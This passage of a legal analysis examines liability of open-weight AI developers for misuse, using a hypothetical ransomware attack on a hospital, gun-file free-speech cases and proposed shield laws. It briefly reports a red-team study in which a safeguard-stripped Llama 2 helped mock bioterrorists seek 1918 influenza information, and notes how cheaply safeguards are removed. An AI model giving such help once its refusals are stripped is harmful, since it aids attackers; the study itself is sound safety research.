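The Rhysida files show how difficult this could be. The hacker used AI throughout the operation, but every confirmed break-in relied on leaked passwords, a default password or software the victim had not updated. IntelFusions concluded that the AI had mainly reduced the effort of trying all these weaknesses together. If the gang got into the hospital with a leaked password, the developer would say the gang had not needed a model. The family could reply that without one, the gang would have attacked fewer places and might never have reached this hospital. That may be true, but the family would need evidence of how the gang chose its targets and how much work the model saved.

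Experiments can help prove that a model caused harm only if they compare what people do with and without it. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...*, asked 17 people to pretend to be bioterrorists and use Meta's Llama 2 to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The original model refused most openly malicious requests, while a version without its safeguards usually tried to answer them and gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nobody did the task with only a search engine, so the experiment shows how much information the safeguards withheld but not how much the model added to what people could already find. For the hospital case, researchers would need to compare similar hackers with and without the model, and give both groups the other tools available at the time.

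Even a good experiment might produce an awkward result. The family has to show that the developer's carelessness was more likely than not the cause. If p is the chance of an attack given what the developer did, and q is the chance if it had been careful, the probability that the carelessness caused an attack that did happen is

(p − q) / p.

The probability that the carelessness caused the attack is more than half only if the carelessness more than doubled the risk. The formula assumes that the carelessness never prevented an attack. In the earlier invented example, publishing the weights added three percentage points to the chance of an attack. If the chance would have been 1% without any release, publishing raised it to 4%.

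| What the developer could have done instead | Chance of an attack | Probability that failing to do this caused the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data, then publish | 3% | 25% |
| Offer the model only through a service | 1.5% | 62.5% |
| Not release the model at all | 1% | 75% |

The release itself was probably the cause of the attack, but releasing a model is not a tort, so the family needs to identify something the developer should have done differently. Under the earlier comparison, a jury could find the developer careless for not filtering the training data, but filtering would probably not have prevented this attack. Offering the model only through a service probably would have prevented it, but under the same comparison this would burden lawful users too much for a jury to require it. The family could therefore lose even if it proved that the developer was careless and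 that its model was probably responsible for the death.

### How courts have relaxed proof of causation

Weil would solve this problem by making developers strictly liable. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules when the usual standard of proof would defeat a whole group of people with good claims. Some of the doctrines he describes would help the patient's family more than others would.

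When a company fails to warn people about a danger, victims can rarely prove that they would have heeded a warning. Many courts therefore presume that they would have, or accept fairly weak evidence of it. The family could similarly ask a judge to presume that the developer would have acted on the results if it had tested its model properly. That seems a modest extension, and it would stop a developer from benefiting from its failure to test. But the family would still have to show that acting on the results would have stopped the gang.

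A broader rule comes from *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which doctors had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug and she later developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The family could argue that publishing the model without proper testing was careless precisely because it made an attack like this one more likely. But the woman's disease was very rare, which made it easier to suspect the overdose. Ransomware gangs attacked hospitals long before they had capable AI models, so an attack on a hospital is much weaker evidence that the developer's carelessness was to blame.

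Courts also tend to require less proof of causation when the defendant's conduct was especially bad. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain decided not to search for a crewman who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. A search might well have failed, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages. Ramakrishnan notes that juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict. A judge who has seen strong evidence of carelessness can therefore let a jury hear a case with weak evidence of causation. This would put a developer that ignored its own test results at more risk than one that made an honest mistake.

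*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be the family's best precedent. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and lacked the sign that California law required for pools without one. Nobody saw what happened. California's highest court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer. The family could argue that a developer that publishes weights likewise gives up both the chance to stop an attacker and the records that would show what the attacker did. The developer would answer that the motel had broken a safety law, whereas no law required the developer to monitor its users. *Haft* also helps less if the family can't show whose model the attacker used, because nobody in that case doubted whose pool it was.

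These doctrines help the family least in identifying the defendant. Market-share liability would probably fail for the reasons that New York's highest court gave in *Hamilton*. Asbestos cases might help more. Many workers had breathed fibres from several companies' products, and courts greatly relaxed the proof that workers needed against each company. If the police found three models on the gang's computer, a judge might similarly let the family sue all three developers without showing which model gave the decisive help. But an asbestos worker generally still has to show exposure to the company's product, and if the police never find the computer, the family has no comparable evidence.

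### Altered models and foreign developers

If the gang used a version that somebody else had stripped of its safeguards, that person would be an obvious defendant, but may be known only by a username. The *Lowy* plaintiffs sued twenty unnamed "John Does" alongside the gun companies. The family could likewise sue an unnamed defendant, then ask a court to order the hosting website to reveal who uploaded the file, but the website might have only a disposable email address. Even if the family found the person, that person might be a hobbyist who couldn't pay damages, so the family would still want to sue the original developer. The developer would argue that the alteration relieved it of responsibility.

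Even a well-known foreign developer may be hard to sue. An American court usually has authority over a foreign company only if the company directed its business towards the state where the case is brought. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's case against an English manufacturer, even though the manufacturer's American distributor had sold the machine that hurt him. A Chinese company that posts weights for the whole world could argue that it did not direct them at any particular state. That argument would be weaker if the company also sold services to customers in the state where it was sued. Even if the family won, they might have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment unless the company had assets in the United States.

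Foreign guns pose less of a problem, because a licensed importer brings them into the country and its name is on the gun. In *Lowy*, the plaintiffs sued the Italian ammunition maker Fiocchi Munizioni together with Fiocchi of America. Model weights don't need an importer. A court would have jurisdiction over an American company that adapted a Chinese model and sold the result, but that helps the family only if the gang used that company's version.

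The strongest open models are now Chinese, so suits would tend to fall on American developers whose models are less capable. Those developers could also defend themselves by arguing that a gang unable to get an American model could have used a Chinese one. In the invented example, suppose that Chinese models alone raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 5%, and that the American release added three more points. The total would be 8%, and the probability that the American release caused the attack would be three in eight. That would be too low for the family to prove that the release caused the death, even if the developer should never have published its model.

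## Published gun files and the free-speech defence

People who publish computer files for printing guns resemble developers of open models more than most gun makers do. Strangers download the files and nobody can get the copies back, whereas most gun makers sell physical objects through distributors and dealers. PLCAA probably does not protect the files either, because it covers guns, ammunition and component parts. The publishers argue instead that the files are speech protected by the First Amendment, and a developer sued over open weights would try the same argument.

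### From the federal demand to New Jersey's ban

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by law student Cody Wilson, published files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down while it decided whether they needed government approval. Export rules restricted technical data about weapons, and the department considered posting such data online to be an export because foreigners could download it. The company complied. By then people had reportedly downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies remained on other websites.

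Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which courts rarely allow. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit voted 2 to 1 not to suspend the rules while the case continued. The majority reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would delay the company, while wrongly allowing publication would leave the files online even if the government later won. It did not decide whether the files were speech. In January 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. A judge could apply the Fifth Circuit's reasoning to a request to halt a release of model weights, which are just as hard to withdraw.

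The government then reversed its position in a 2018 settlement, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay almost $40,000 of its legal costs. Several states sued to stop this, and Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the settlement because the government may have broken federal law by agreeing to it, SCVNews reported. Lasnik presumed that the company had a First Amendment right to share the files. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Federal Judge Rules Against Cody Wilson's Settlement with State Dept*, he wrote that the right was "currently abridged, but it has not been abrogated". The company could still deliver files in other ways, and it began mailing them to customers on USB drives.

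In 2020 the government took most gun files off the State Department's list of controlled weapons data. Another Seattle judge blocked that change, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the block in 2021.

By then the main dispute was with New Jersey. As Judge Cheryl Krause recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the state's attorney general wrote to the company in July 2018, claiming that publishing the files violated the state's laws on public nuisance and negligence. Cities and victims had brought both claims against gun makers. The state never had to prove them, because in November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey except licensed manufacturers. Since 2020 the company has screened visitors to its website and refused files to New Jersey residents without a federal licence.

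The company challenged the new law, and the case moved between courts for years. The Fifth Circuit thought a Texas judge had been wrong to transfer it to New Jersey and asked for it back, but the New Jersey judge kept it.

### Three earlier cases about code

Whether code is speech was already an old question. Two of the leading cases arose because the government also restricted exports of encryption software.

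In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program without first getting a licence. Programmers write and read source code, which software translates into object code for computers to run. The Ninth Circuit held that this source code was expression because cryptographers used it to state their ideas exactly, test them and check each other's work. The court gave no opinion on object code. One judge dissented, calling encryption source code a "building tool". The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding precedent.

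The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which another professor brought over the same rules. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. But they thought the government could still regulate what code does if the rule passed intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a law not aimed at the ideas in speech can restrict that speech to serve an important interest, as long as it does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

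*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how much regulation that test allows. Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, in both source and object code. The Second Circuit accepted that both kinds of code can be speech when programmers share them, but it upheld the federal ban on distributing such programs because Congress had aimed the ban at what the program made a computer do. Corley could still describe the program and criticise the ban, but he could not post the program.

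### The Third Circuit's test

The Third Circuit ruled on New Jersey's law on 12 February 2026. It agreed with the other courts that code can be speech, but held that anyone claiming First Amendment protection for code must show that the use at issue expresses something. Under the ruling, "purely functional code" gets no protection.

Krause thought *Junger* was wrong to compare code to sheet music, because a score has no purely functional use. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of doing so. But nobody has a First Amendment right to kick people. Likewise, the judges thought that a state can ban distributing ransomware, and that a manufacturer can be liable for damage its defective code causes.

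Under the Third Circuit's test, a judge considers the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and what, if anything, the code communicates. Defense Distributed had not supplied enough facts to apply the test. It had listed types of file and asserted that all of them had technical, artistic and political value. Some were plain text files about gun laws, and New Jersey had not banned those files. The trial judge had invited the company to add detail and it had refused, so the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

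Both sides could welcome the Third Circuit's ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interpreted it as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) claimed more than the judges decided. They held that the company had not shown a barrier, but did not decide whether these particular files are speech or, if they are, whether New Jersey may ban them anyway.

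The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case. Defense Distributed (2026) argues in its petition to the Supreme Court that the appeals courts now disagree about whether code that communicates something is covered "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026), and the justices have not yet decided whether to take the case.

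### California's suit against Gatalog

Sharing gun files is a crime in New Jersey, while California lets people sue those who do it. California's statute covers anyone who knowingly distributes the files to a person in the state, with exceptions such as licensed manufacturers and the police. Courts can order distributors to stop and impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. In some cases distributors are also strictly liable for injuries and property damage. Since January 2026 a second provision has covered anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps others make guns unlawfully.

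In February 2026 California and the city of San Francisco sued the Gatalog Foundation, CTRLPew and three men who run them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the defendants offered free files for more than 150 guns and illegal accessories, with nothing to stop Californians from downloading them. State investigators downloaded files and made a working handgun. The state also alleges that the gun used to kill Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in 2024 was based on one of the group's designs.

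California's allegations about intent are much stronger than Mexico's were against the gun makers. The defendants sold merchandise with the words "Laugh on the grave of gun control", and two of them ran a company selling parts to complete the printed guns. Recklessness is enough under the new provision, so California does not have to prove that the defendants wanted anyone to break the law, but it has evidence that they did.

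The state is asking for penalties and a court order, not damages for victims. Nobody appears to have tested the strict liability rule by suing a publisher over a shooting.

CTRLPew and its manager, Alexander Holladay, responded by suing California officials in federal court in Florida, where they live and work. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) calls the files "digital sculptures" that people rotate, compare and collect. It describes one model of a pistol frame decorated with hearts and a cartoon of Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, to mock him. This is the sort of detail the Third Circuit had found missing. It makes a good free-speech case for that model, though not necessarily for the plainer ones.

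The plaintiffs also argue that a file cannot make anything until a person has used other software to turn it into instructions for a machine. The judges in *Corley* reasoned that a brief human step does not make a program any less functional. A developer of open weights would face the same objection if it argued that weights do nothing until somebody loads them and types a prompt.

Holladay's complaint about timing may have more force. He says he put the material online years before the provisions in question took effect, and that California is demanding penalties anyway. A developer that had already published a model could raise the same objection if a state later passed a law on dangerous weights.

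Defense Distributed's free-speech argument failed more clearly when the company was defending a machine. San Diego County sued over the company's milling machine, which can make gun parts, and a state judge refused to dismiss the suit as retaliation for the company's political advocacy, ArcaMax reported. The judge then barred sales of the machine in California, according to Giffords' *Ghost gun company stopped from selling machine in California* (2025).

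### Are weights speech?

No court appears to have decided whether the free-speech defence covers publishing open weights. The federal judge in *Garcia* was not ready to hold that a chatbot's replies were speech, but a decision about replies would not settle the question about weights, because a developer can publish weights without the model ever producing a reply.

The developer's best argument is that researchers use weights to check one another's results and to study how a model represents ideas or why it refuses a request. They publish weights alongside their papers, and often a result cannot be reproduced without them. The Ninth Circuit relied on uses like these in *Bernstein*. It should not matter that a layperson sees only a list of numbers, since most people cannot read encryption code either. The developer could add that it chose how the model should behave, much as an editor chooses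 what a magazine is like.

The best argument against treating weights as speech is that people can learn from an object that isn't anyone's message, as biologists learn from a cell. A programmer who publishes source code chose each line and expects other programmers to follow it, but nobody chooses a model's weights one by one, and even the developer cannot tell what they mean by reading them. Almost everyone who downloads weights wants to run the model, which makes weights more like object code than source code.

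The developer might reply that weights are at least information, and that the Supreme Court once wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. Defense Distributed made the same argument about its gun files. The Third Circuit treated the Supreme Court's statement as a remark that did not decide the earlier case. It preferred to compare the files to navigational charts, which people use as tools even though they convey information.

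Under the Third Circuit's test, the strength of a free-speech defence depends on the particular release. A university that publishes a small model so that other laboratories can examine it would have a good case, because researchers would be sharing findings with other researchers. A company that publishes a powerful model for businesses to run would have a weaker case, although some researchers would study that model too. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write ransomware and posts it on a criminal forum would have almost no case.

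In the hospital example, the developer would probably do best to show what researchers had learned from the model. A court that accepted this evidence might well agree that weights are sometimes speech. But as *Corley* shows, it could still allow the state to regulate what the model does.

### Banning a release and paying for harm

A law that forbids publication and a judgment for damages restrict a developer differently, and the First Amendment treats them differently too.

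A law requiring a government licence to publish weights would be most at risk. If weights are speech, this is close to the prior restraint challenged in *Bernstein*. A ban on publishing models that can carry out certain attacks would have a better chance, because a judge could apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*. A ban on models that express certain opinions would almost certainly fail.

A ban on capable models would be difficult to defend because it would block so much lawful use. A person without a manufacturer's licence generally may not print a gun in New Jersey, so the state's file ban mostly blocks files whose practical use there is already a crime, though it also keeps them from people who only want to look at them. By contrast, hospitals and almost everyone else who downloads an open model may lawfully run it. The state would have to explain why it could not protect hospitals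 with a narrower rule, perhaps a delay in release while they fix their systems or an exception for researchers. The exception would leave much of the expressive use intact, but it would help only researchers the state approved.

The patient's family would be seeking money after a death, so their suit would not force anyone to get permission before publishing. The First Amendment would still apply, because the Supreme Court has held since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that damages can restrict speech as a criminal penalty does. Courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers liable when readers act on what they have read. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), the Fifth Circuit overturned a verdict against a magazine after a 14-year-old died trying a dangerous practice it had described.

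The best-known exception is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), which concerned a manual for contract killers that a man had followed closely when he murdered three people. The Fourth Circuit let the victims' relatives sue the publisher for aiding and abetting, partly because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help would-be murderers. The parties later settled. If a developer promoted its model to ransomware gangs, a victim's family could use *Rice* to argue that free speech was no defence. Because *Rice* relied partly on the publisher's intent, the First Amendment would be most useful to a developer that had merely been careless.

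A careless developer would say its case was like *Herceg*. The family would reply that the magazine in *Herceg* gave its reader an idea, while the model did part of the work. The Ninth Circuit used the same distinction in the mushroom encyclopedia case to decide which publications counted as products, contrasting the book with aeronautical charts. On this question too, the developer would do much better if its model had only advised the gang. A judge might then require proof of intent instead of treating the family's claim as an ordinary tort suit.

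Krause's remark about defective code would help the family only a little. It was not necessary to the decision, and it concerned products whose faulty code causes damage, whereas the model in the hospital example did what the gang asked.

### The Second Amendment

Gun companies also have a Second Amendment argument, which has become more useful since 2022, when the Supreme Court began requiring governments to justify gun laws by pointing to a historical tradition of similar regulation. A judge may not uphold a law simply because it would save lives. In July 2026 the full Third Circuit relied on the Second Amendment to strike down New Jersey's ban on certain semi-automatic guns and high-capacity magazines (Law360, *Full 3rd. Circ. Wipes Out New Jersey Assault Weapons Ban*). The following month a Texas judge ruled that the federal rule on ghost-gun kits conflicts with a colonial tradition of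 making guns at home (Law360, *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*). The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on that rule had settled only whether the gun statutes authorised it. The Texas judge's order protects Defense Distributed by name (TechSpot, *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*, 2026).

The Second Amendment protects people who want to have guns, so a company that publishes files has to connect its claim to theirs. Defense Distributed failed to do this in New Jersey, where the judges found no allegation that anyone had tried to print a gun and been stopped. CTRLPew's suit includes a Florida man whose home-made gun keeps breaking. He says Holladay has designed a stronger version but will not publish it because of California's suit.

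A developer could copy that tactic by suing together with researchers who need the weights, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive speech. But the Constitution does not expressly protect making or using a computer program, as it does owning a gun, so a state could defend a law on open weights by showing how much harm it would prevent.

A developer could argue that a model with hacking abilities is itself a weapon, and that the Second Amendment therefore protects it. But having called its model a weapon could hurt the developer's defence if a patient's family later sued.

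## Proposals to shield open-weight developers from suits

Even a developer with a good free-speech argument would have to persuade a judge that its weights are speech. A statute could protect it more reliably, as PLCAA protects gun makers. Lawmakers have proposed several ways to limit AI developers' liability, but none of the main proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### What developers rely on now

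Most published models come with a licence in which the developer disclaims liability. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), writing for a consumer-advocacy group in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, note that courts have mostly let software companies avoid liability through licence terms. A company that sells power tools or toys, by contrast, generally cannot avoid liability for a dangerous defect by printing a disclaimer on the box. The GPL, a widely used free-software licence, disclaims any warranty on the ground that the software is free of charge.

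A licence binds only the people who accept it. If the hospital had run the model itself and lost files because of a fault, the developer could rely on the disclaimer against the hospital, but the patient never accepted any terms. Some licences, including Meta's Llama licences, also require users to cover the developer's losses if a third party sues, but a ransomware gang will not do so.

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball suggests relying much more on contracts. AI systems would negotiate how a developer and each business customer share the risks, and participating developers would be immune from tort claims. A reader objected that the main dispute over AI liability concerns a careless developer and an injured stranger who have no contract with each other. Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders,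 but bystanders would not take part in negotiating the amount. The scheme also assumes that developers know their customers, and developers of open weights do not.

Section 230 is a poor fit for a different reason. It only stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content. It might protect a website that hosts the weights, though courts have not settled whether weights count as such content. The developer made the file, so it would have to argue that the model only rearranges text other people wrote. But the statute treats anyone partly responsible for creating content as a provider of it, and a developer would struggle to deny any part in what its model produces.

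The family could also argue that their complaint has nothing to do with publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the parents of people killed in a car crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Section 230 did not apply because the parents blamed the design of Snap's own product.

Many people in the software world also assume that a developer cannot be liable for something it gives away. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces this assumption to the doctrine of charitable immunity. From the 1870s, many American courts refused to let patients sue charitable hospitals, partly because damages would use up money that donors had given for care. Judges began to reject the doctrine in the 1940s and have now largely abandoned it. Choi argues that a developer who publishes code or a model still has to take reasonable care, even if the release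 is generous and very useful.

Charitable immunity would have been a weak defence in the hospital example even when it was common. Some states applied it only to suits by people who had accepted the charity's help, so a stranger the charity injured could still sue.

*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) draws a comparison with donated food and blood. Judges did not treat donors more leniently for being charitable, but legislatures later created limited safe harbours. A 1996 federal law, for example, protects people who donate food to nonprofit groups in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent.

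Supporters of a shield usually argue that volunteers need it. Someone who maintains a free program in the evenings has no lawyers or insurance, and might stop if a stranger's misuse could lead to a lawsuit. This is a good reason to protect hobbyists, but a weaker one for protecting a company that spent $100 million on training a model. In 1997 Congress protected volunteers for nonprofit organisations from most suits over ordinary carelessness, but left the organisations themselves open to suit. A similar rule could protect a student who adapts a model and posts the result, but not a company like Meta.

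### Proposed shields

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would protect developers when licensed professionals use their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it in June 2025. If a doctor used a model to read a scan and it missed a tumour, the patient could not sue the developer over the error. To qualify, the developer would have to:

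- publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results and limitations;
- publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety and giving written reasons for each omission;
- tell professionals about the model's known limitations and the ways it fails.

The developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity for later harm that the delay caused. It would also lose immunity for recklessness or deliberate misconduct. An open-weight developer could meet these conditions because they concern documents, which it can still change after people have downloaded the model.

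The RISE Act would not help the developer in the hospital example, since a ransomware gang is not a licensed professional serving a client. A patient injured by a careless doctor could still sue the doctor. According to Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis said that the act "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. Senator Craig likewise denied that PLCAA gave gun companies immunity, but shooting victims are usually left to seek payment from the shooter, while most doctors carry malpractice insurance.

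PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the RISE Act still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for much larger disasters. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it. It applies to a "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that does something criminal with no meaningful human intervention. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing.

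In exchange for this protection, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. It loses the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. These conditions are easy for a developer of open weights to meet. Only a developer that deploys the model itself has to explain in its protocol how it will watch for harm. Every protocol must set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the developer might do when a model reaches them, but the bill does not require the developer to hold back such a model.

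SB 3444 would leave the developer in the hospital example unprotected because only one patient died. If a published model had acted alone and killed 100 people, the developer could be immune. This has some logic, since a company can insure against ordinary claims more easily than against a catastrophe that might bankrupt it, but the families of 100 victims need compensation as much as the family of one.

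Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's preferred bill, SB 3444, was unlikely to pass because it was so weak. Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, that would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable when their models seriously harm children. The state senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). A state shield would also have limited value for open weights because people can use a downloaded model anywhere. If the model contributed to a death in Indiana, a court would probably apply Indiana's law.

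In March 2026 the White House proposed something closer to PLCAA. Its legislative framework asks Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. Proskauer (2026) notes that this differs in form from Section 230 but would serve a similar purpose.

A ransomware attack is a third party's unlawful conduct, but it is unclear whether an award of damages would count as a penalty. Alston & Bird could not tell how much state law the White House meant to override. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the framework also discourages Congress from overriding traditional state powers to enforce general laws. The family would argue that negligence is such a law because it applies to hospitals, drivers and gun makers. The developer would answer that a shield that excluded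 negligence claims would protect it from very little.

The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported praise from the technology industry but no consensus in Congress. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have suspended for three years state laws specifically regulating AI development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such a rule would not clearly cover ordinary negligence claims, but it could well block an industry responsibility law for AI developers like New York's law for gun companies.

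Obernolte and Trahan then turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. Capitol Releases describes the bill's override of state law as narrower than the draft's. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill.

Other proposals would protect only developers that meet certain standards. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers could not be held liable in tort when users misuse their models. Ball acknowledges that developers of open weights often cannot monitor for misuse. If a certifier required monitoring, it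 would exclude open weights. If it did not, developers that give up monitoring would receive the same protection as those that continue it.

Garcia and colleagues designed a similar scheme specifically for open models. A developer whose model passed tests before release would face lenient rules like those for ordinary software. A developer that skipped certification could still publish, but would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm. This gives developers a much stronger reason to test than a shield alone would. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has proposed varying the strength of shields by risk, but the risk of a model that strangers can alter is hard to measure. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that stripping a model's safeguards takes very little computing power, so a rule based on the amount used in training can overlook the most dangerous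 changes.

### Proposals to make suits easier

Some lawmakers want to expand liability instead. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, settling that question in the family's favour, and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design and similar failures. It would also require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits. That would help a family serve papers on a Chinese developer, though collecting damages could still be difficult.

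Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* said it was unclear whether the Trump administration would support the bill or consider it an unwelcome burden on developers. The bill has not become law. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat had also proposed a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages.

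The European Union has already expanded liability through a new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract, and they owe the victim no less if a third party contributed to the harm. Ball wrote that the EU's reforms do not apply to AI systems, but this directive does. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

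The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that published a research model would probably qualify, but a chip company that published a model to increase its sales might not. A company that restricts who may use its model would have trouble calling it free software. Garcia and colleagues compare releasing weights alone to giving away a finished program without its source code.

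If the hospital were in France, the family could therefore have a claim against a commercial publisher of open weights without proving carelessness. They would still have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which may not be true of a model that a gang had deliberately altered. They would also have to show that the defect contributed to the patient's death. But the directive lets judges presume some of these facts when the technology makes them too hard to prove.

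### The gun statute and the AI bills compared

The table sets PLCAA beside the two AI shields that have full statutory texts.

| | PLCAA | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Licensed gun makers, importers and dealers, ammunition sellers, and trade associations | Developers, including anyone who modifies a model or offers it under their own brand | Developers of models that needed very large amounts of computing |
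| Which suits it stops | Those over harm from criminal misuse of a gun | Those over a model's errors when a licensed professional uses it for a client | Those over critical harms |
| What forfeits protection | Conduct within an exception, such as knowingly breaking a law on gun sales | Recklessness, deliberate misconduct, or failing to publish the required documents | Recklessness, intent, or failing to meet the publication and protocol rules |
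| Safety duties in exchange | None, though other laws already regulated the trade | Publish documents and keep them up to date | Publish a safety protocol, follow it, and report test results |
| Can other states add exceptions? | Yes, by passing laws on the sale or marketing of guns | No | They do not need to, because the bill covers only claims under Illinois law |
| Would it protect the developer in the hospital example? | Almost certainly, if Congress copied it for AI | No | No |

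PLCAA protects a careless company much more than either AI bill would, because both bills have a general exception for recklessness and PLCAA does not. A developer that published weights after its own tests showed the model could disable a hospital might well count as reckless, and would then lose the protection of either bill. But recklessness generally requires awareness of a serious risk, so a developer that ran fewer tests would be harder to call reckless. SB 3444 partly addresses this by requiring a testing protocol, but it largely lets the developer decide what the protocol contains.

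The RISE Act leaves states less room than PLCAA does. It preserves state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, and claims arising from use outside professional work, but it has no equivalent of PLCAA's predicate exception, which new state laws can satisfy. A state could pass a law requiring developers to do more testing, but a patient hurt by a model's error could not use a breach of that law to defeat the immunity.

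Gun makers were already subject to licensing and record-keeping rules when they received immunity, but no American statute requires a licence to publish a model. Developers do have more duties than they did a few years ago. The Future of Privacy Forum lists safety laws for the most advanced models in California and New York, and a similar one in Illinois that was awaiting the governor's signature in mid-2026. These laws mostly require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They do not require developers to check who downloads a model.

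An immunity with a predicate exception would still allow suits over violations of some laws, such as California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer could publish a dangerous model without violating these laws, whereas a gun maker that knowingly ships to an unlicensed dealer breaks the law.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill to create a duty of care for developers and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The senators had published no text. The bill would cover only models with the most advanced abilities, which Reuters attributed to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so most open weights might fall outside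 both the duty and the government's power to block a release.

### Arguments for and against a shield

Supporters of a shield worry that juries might wrongly decide a safer design was feasible, and that judges might extend liability further with each case. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, discusses the possibility that insurers might then refuse to cover AI companies, in which case the richest companies could pay claims themselves but new competitors could not. This matters for open weights because much of their value lies in helping small firms compete.

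Makers of cars, drugs and medical devices face the same juries, usually without general immunity, which weakens the case for a shield. Judges can dismiss weak claims and overturn unreasonable verdicts, as they often did in the gun cases. Congress passed PLCAA after years of suits against the gun industry, but if it shielded open-weight developers now, it would be guessing at the size of the problem. Waiting also has a drawback, since the mere possibility of a large verdict may deter a developer or insurer.

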